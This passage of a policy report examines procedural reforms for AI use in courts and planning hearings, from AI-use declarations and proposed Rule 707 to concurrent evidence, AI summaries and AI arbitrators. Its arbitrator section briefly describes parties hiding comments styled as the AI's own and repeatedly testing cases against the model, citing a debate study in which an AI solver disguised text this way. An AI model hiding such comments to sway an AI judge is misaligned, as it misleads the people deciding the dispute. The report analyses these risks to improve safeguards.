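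## Changes to procedure and the evidence for them

Checking citations catches only one kind of error. Courts and planning bodies have tried or proposed many other changes. Most are meant to restore an assumption that hearings share with AI debate. Few have been tested to see whether they make decisions more accurate.

| Measure | Assumption it supports | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring AI use | Falsehoods cost something | In use, effect on accuracy unknown |
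| Costs orders and fines | Falsehoods cost something | In use, with laboratory support where the truth is known |
| Proposed Rule 707 | The judge can follow the point | Proposed and stalled |
| Joint and court-appointed experts | The judge can follow the point | In use, judged mainly on cost and users' opinions |
| Concurrent evidence | The judge can follow the point | In use, judged mainly on time and users' opinions |
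| Word limits and forms | The judge has enough attention | In use, tested for accuracy only with AI debaters |
| Fees | The judge has enough attention | In use, with British data on volume and success rates |
| AI summaries | The judge has enough attention | Tested for speed, with a looser check of quality |
| AI arbitrators | The judge has enough attention | In use for some construction disputes |
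| Funding for experts | Matched advocates | In use in a few places, with indirect laboratory support |
| Access to models and data | Matched advocates | Ordered in some cases, and part of the draft Rule 707 |

### Declaring AI use

In September 2024 the Planning Inspectorate asked anyone who had used AI to create or alter part of a document to name the tool, give the sources behind its output and label the AI content wherever it appeared. In February 2026 it replaced most of this with a short statement, which can go in a covering email, where people say what they used AI for, what checks they made and that they take responsibility for the result. The Inspectorate still asked for the tool's name in the February version, but it dropped this from the latest one.

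The change partly answers the objection that labelling AI text is impractical. Word processors and search engines now have AI built in, and the Planning Inspectorate accepts that users "often cannot tell where or when those features have operated". It therefore exempts spelling, grammar and formatting tools and asks only about deliberate, substantial use. Some lawyers oppose even this limited requirement. Bloomberg Law's *AI Use in Law Practice Needs Common Sense, Not More Court Rules* quotes the legal journalist Robert Ambrogi, who sees no need for new rules and calls American courts' varying requirements "Babel-like".

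The shorter statement also dropped the request for sources, which was probably the most useful part, because an inspector can check a river-gauge record but learns little from the name of a chatbot. In Wales, by contrast, PEDW's *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* (2026) tells people to link to the original source and not to cite the AI tool as one. The inspector may reject evidence whose source is unclear. Links should help inspectors check facts such as a recorded river level, but they cannot show that one statistical method is better than another.

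Declarations may also penalise honesty, since people who don't declare their AI use gain an advantage if inspectors discount declared AI text. Discounting it might not improve decisions either, since spotting the manipulation did not help the judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates.

In cases with several experts, the English guidance requires each expert who used AI to make a separate declaration. This could help at an inquiry, because the other side knows whom to question about which document.

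### Costs orders and fines

Both planning bodies warn that misusing AI could count as unreasonable behaviour and lead to a costs award. PEDW adds that anyone who submits inaccurate evidence, knowingly or negligently, may have to pay what others spent on checking or answering it. It also tells people never to submit anything they do not understand, since they may be cross-examined on it.

Courts have gone further by imposing sanctions. In the *Ayinde* housing case, the judge who first dealt with the false authorities ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) describes American judges as "AI firewalls" and reports that sanctions on lawyers are mounting. Charlotin's list of cases has kept growing, but this doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because AI use probably grew too and the total might have been higher without sanctions.

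A penalty deters people only to the extent that they expect to be caught. Suppose the penalty for a false statement is £1,500 if it is exposed. With the detection rates used earlier as an illustration, 60% for invented citations and 5% for wrong modelling assumptions, the expected penalty is £900 for the citation and £75 for the assumption. To deter both equally, the penalty for the assumption would have to be £18,000. Few courts would impose that for a choice some competent hydrologists would defend, particularly after *Halton*. Fines worked well in the laboratory, but the experimenter there knew the correct answer and could therefore identify false statements.

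### Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. A party might avoid it by presenting an AI system's output through somebody who, in the words of Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, merely "pressed the button". Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. It would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The party would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702:

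- the evidence will help the judge or jury
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- it applies them reliably to the case.

The original version exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules, counted 59 public comments. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad and might cover emails, although the rule applied only to output equivalent to expert opinion. Others worried about the cost to litigants. The federal magistrate judges' association preferred to wait and see what problems arose.

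Other critics thought the rule too lenient because it seemed to invite parties to use AI in place of an expert. The committee's reporter replied that AI output is already easier to admit than expert testimony. In one of his examples, a woman hid an Apple tracking device in an envelope and followed it to the home of a man accused of stealing mail. The court accepted the tracking evidence even though she could not explain how the device worked.

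Critics and supporters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness in US Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had found no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said AI evidence was already reaching courts without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because the witness's claim covers only generative AI, which does not include police tools such as facial recognition.

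On 7 May 2026 the committee preferred a new draft, which refers to "artificial intelligence" and would require notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless validation studies show that the system is seldom wrong.

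The committee did not advance this draft, which would need a new round of public comment. Furman reports that members wanted technologists to examine it first. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee that oversees the rules sent it back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, one question for it was whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

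The rule would not have covered a dispute between two hydrologists who both used AI, because Rule 702 already applies to their testimony. Judges applying Rule 702 have begun to set limits on how experts use AI. In a patent case, a judge excluded a damages calculation partly because the expert could not explain how a commercial tool scored the patents. In a case about a log-splitting tool, another judge admitted an engineer's opinion because he had reached it himself and used ChatGPT only to confirm it.

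Rule 707 would also depend on judges' ability to assess error rates, which few of the judges in Gatowski's survey clearly understood. The revised draft reduces this difficulty by usually requiring an expert whom the other side can question. For an AI flood tool tested on hundreds of rivers, though, evidence admitted under the exception, without an expert, might be more informative than an expert's testimony.

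### One expert for both sides

A court can also ask a neutral expert. Since 1999, English civil courts have been able to order the parties to share a single joint expert, whom both instruct and may question in writing. The Lord Chancellor's Department reviewed the civil justice reforms in *Further Findings* (2002) and concluded that joint experts seemed to have worked well, probably encouraging earlier settlement and a less combative approach. The review did not check whether the experts' opinions were correct.

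Cecil and Willging surveyed American federal judges for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993 and found that only about a fifth of them had ever appointed their own expert. Those who had done so almost always decided the issue in line with the expert's advice. This is reassuring if the experts were right, but it also means that a court is likely to adopt a neutral expert's mistake.

Lambert and Oytana (2019), in *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts*, modelled how a judge and an appointed expert affect each other's work. The chance of a correct decision is

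μe + (1 − e)ηj

where e is the expert's effort, j is the judge's effort, μ is the quality of a diligent expert's finding, and η is how far the judge's own effort helps, which is less in a complex case. Suppose μ is 0.9. If the judge working alone would be right 80% of the time, even a fully diligent expert adds only 10 percentage points. If the judge would be right 30% of the time, the expert adds 60. An appointed expert is therefore worth much more for the flood statistics than for the culvert.

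The model also predicts that judges may leave too much of the work to the expert and appoint one too often. Lambert and Oytana suggest matching the use of experts to the complexity of the case. The model leaves out the parties, who could be the only people able to notice that the expert is wrong.

Suppose a joint expert is wrong in 10% of cases and the judge always agrees. If the parties' advisers exposed half of those errors and no false objections succeeded, the error rate would fall to 5%. But false objections will sometimes succeed, and paying for advisers uses up part of the money that a joint expert saves. Under the English compromise in *Daniels v Walker* (2000), a court may let a party obtain another report if it has good reason to dispute the joint expert's. A residents' group would still need to know enough hydrology, or have a capable enough AI system, to find a good reason.

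### Questioning opposing experts together

In concurrent evidence, also called "hot-tubbing", the opposing experts give evidence at the same time. They usually meet beforehand and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. At the hearing, the judge takes them through the disagreements one by one. Each expert can comment on the other's answers, and the lawyers can then ask questions.

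In the flood-risk appeal, the joint statement might help most, because it could reduce 400 pages to two disagreements, over the culvert and the statistical method. The inspector could then ask each hydrologist why the other's method was unsuitable for this river, and get an immediate reply. Someone who had submitted a chatbot's analysis without understanding it would probably struggle to answer, as the expert in *Matter of Weber* did.

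Australian tribunals and courts developed concurrent expert evidence, in which the parties' experts testify together. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated its use in Sydney in 2005, and most of its members thought it made expert evidence more objective and easier to compare. In England, Hazel Genn studied a pilot in the Manchester courts and published interim findings in 2012. Judges and lawyers were generally positive and thought it saved time, but few cases had used it. English civil procedure rules have expressly provided for it since 2013, and a Civil Justice Council review in 2016 also found broad support among judges.

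These evaluations relied heavily on participants' opinions, and none could compare the decisions with known right answers. Judges may feel they understand a dispute better without deciding it better. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people who discussed a debate together did not become measurably more accurate. The Australian legal scholar Gary Edmond has argued that supporters of concurrent evidence rely on an idealised picture of how scientists behave. A confident expert could still dominate a hesitant one who is right.

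### Word limits, forms and fees

American federal appeals courts generally limit a party's main brief to 13,000 words. Controls on public comments in planning are much looser, so the Planning Advisory Service (PAS) has written guidelines for the AI systems that draft these comments. Under the guidelines, a comment on a planning application should be 800 to 1,000 words long, use set headings, and separate fact, interpretation and opinion. The AI system should flag any policy or case it cannot confirm. The guidelines are a proposal with no means of enforcement, so they depend on AI systems following them.

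A 1,000-word limit would cut the time needed to read the 160-page critique in the Midlands from more than five hours to about five minutes. It would do little about campaigns, because the 1,588 objections in Manchester would take 132 hours to read at the same speed if each reached the limit.

The best evidence on how length limits affect accuracy comes from Kenton and colleagues' AI debates. A word limit stopped the critic from winning by writing more, but it also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. A length limit on planning submissions could cause the same problem for a resident who has found a real error in a flood model. Attaching the calculation to a short main statement would preserve the detail, as long as somebody reads the attachment when the statement gives them a reason to.

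Nobody has reported whether the Irish commissioner's web form and fee improved decisions, but there is better evidence on fees from Britain. In 2013 the government began charging people up to £1,200 to take an employment claim to a full hearing. Claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mainly discouraged weak claims, a larger share of the remaining claims should have succeeded. But the Supreme Court, which ruled the fees unlawful in 2017, noted that the share had fallen. Some employers may have delayed settling strong claims to see whether the claimant would pay, which makes the figures harder to interpret. Still, they suggest that a fee reduces a tribunal's workload by turning away sound claims as well as weak ones.

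### What an AI summary leaves out

In a trial at Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves two councils, AI took 16 minutes to summarise consultation comments that took officers 18.5 hours. The trial covered three consultations on draft planning guidance, not technical disputes. Green, Lord and colleagues report in *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* that officers spent 65 hours in total processing, summarising and answering the comments. The tool therefore removed at most 28% of the work. Officers still read every comment, according to the Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*.

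To check accuracy, officers summarised the same comments by hand, and the planning service compared their summaries with the AI's. It found no noticeable difference in quality. Where the summaries differed, either the wording varied harmlessly or the AI had included points that the officers had left out. The service had helped to develop the tool, and neither it nor the developers gave an error rate. An AI summary that matches an officer's may still be incomplete, since officers leave things out too.

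Five pairs of summaries in Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* illustrate this. In one pair, the officer recorded a complaint that the draft said too little about improving Addenbrooke's Hospital. The AI summary instead listed objections to five other paragraphs, including a claim that the draft was wrong about two new hospitals. Anyone who read only one summary would have missed everything in the other. In another pair, the AI incorrectly expanded the abbreviation for "supplementary planning document", a harmless error that was easy to notice.

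Green and colleagues say that the tool's design makes invented, missing or misleading points impossible, because a second AI checks each summary against the original. The hospital example is hard to reconcile with this claim. The tool also filters out violent language and mentions of self-harm, which could remove a relevant passage, for example from an objection about assaults in an unlit underpass.

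Five more planning authorities then tried the tool. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports time savings of around 90%, although some authorities needed two to three weeks to redact and format the comments and correct the output. In Greenwich the tool attached some comments to the wrong policy. Some early reports did not show how many people had raised each issue.

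Several safeguards would catch some of these errors. People commenting in Greater Cambridge can correct an instant summary of their own comment before they submit it, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). They can also opt out of AI summaries, and about 5% did so in a recent consultation. In appeals, the Planning Inspectorate requires councils to send the original documents, because a summary might omit something the inspector has to consider. Highlighting may be safer than summarising. In the experiment with law students described earlier, highlighting saved time but summarising did not.

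### AI arbitrators

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties agree to use. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties want decided on documents alone. Its developers built it using more than 1,500 past construction awards. Both sides must agree to use the system. It then analyses their claims and evidence and drafts a reasoned award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final decision.

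An AI system that drafts awards can read everything the parties file, which a busy arbitrator may not. It may also judge some questions better than a lay person, as GPT-5.2 did in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though GPT-5.2 could answer most of those questions before the debate began. Comparing the system's drafts with past awards would be an easy test, but it would measure agreement with human arbitrators, who may have been wrong.

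The human reviewer is in a similar position to the people in that experiment who heard an AI consultant argue unopposed and became more confident but no more accurate. Letting each party criticise the draft award before the arbitrator signs it would provide the missing opposing arguments.

The parties could also exploit an AI judge in new ways. A party could hide comments in a delivery record and write them to look like the AI's own, much as Kenton and colleagues' solver did in its answers, or it could test versions of its case on the same AI model until one won. The arbitrator might notice the hidden comments but could not detect the testing.

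### Paying for experts and opening the models

Parties who draft their submissions with AI still need money for fieldwork such as a river survey, and public or compulsory funding could provide it. California's utilities regulator can order a utility to cover a consumer group's costs, including its experts, if the group made a substantial contribution to the decision. This rewards useful evidence rather than volume, but the group must find the money first. New York has required developers of large power plants to pay into a fund that local councils and residents can use to hire experts in time for the hearing.

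Experiments with staged trials give some indirect support for funding expert advisers, since experts found research flaws that lawyers usually missed. But opposing experts also made jurors doubt sound research. Funding would probably help most when the adviser tells the advocate what to ask or writes a joint statement with the other side's expert.

Providing objectors with an independent technical adviser need not be expensive. At £10,000 for each of the 338 English appeals decided after inquiries in the year to June 2026, it would have cost about £3.4 million, or less if advisers were provided only where needed, since many of those inquiries had no such objectors or no serious technical dispute.

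An adviser also needs material to examine, as the Horizon claimants' expert needed Fujitsu's error logs. The draft note to Rule 707 would have judges consider whether the opponent can use the AI system, for instance through a research licence, and whether its output can be reproduced from the records it keeps. They would also consider whether the opponent has received as much information as a human expert would have to disclose. One supporter of the rule wanted more guidance on proprietary systems whose owners refuse to reveal the code or training data.

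For a chatbot's analysis, the prompts and discarded answers may matter more than the code, because they would show whether a party had asked the same question many times and filed only the answer it liked best. Lawyers would probably resist disclosing the prompts, which can reveal their strategy. A conventional flood model raises fewer difficulties. With the developer's files, the residents' adviser could rerun the model with the culvert half blocked and find out within four hours whether the disagreement about the culvert affects any houses.
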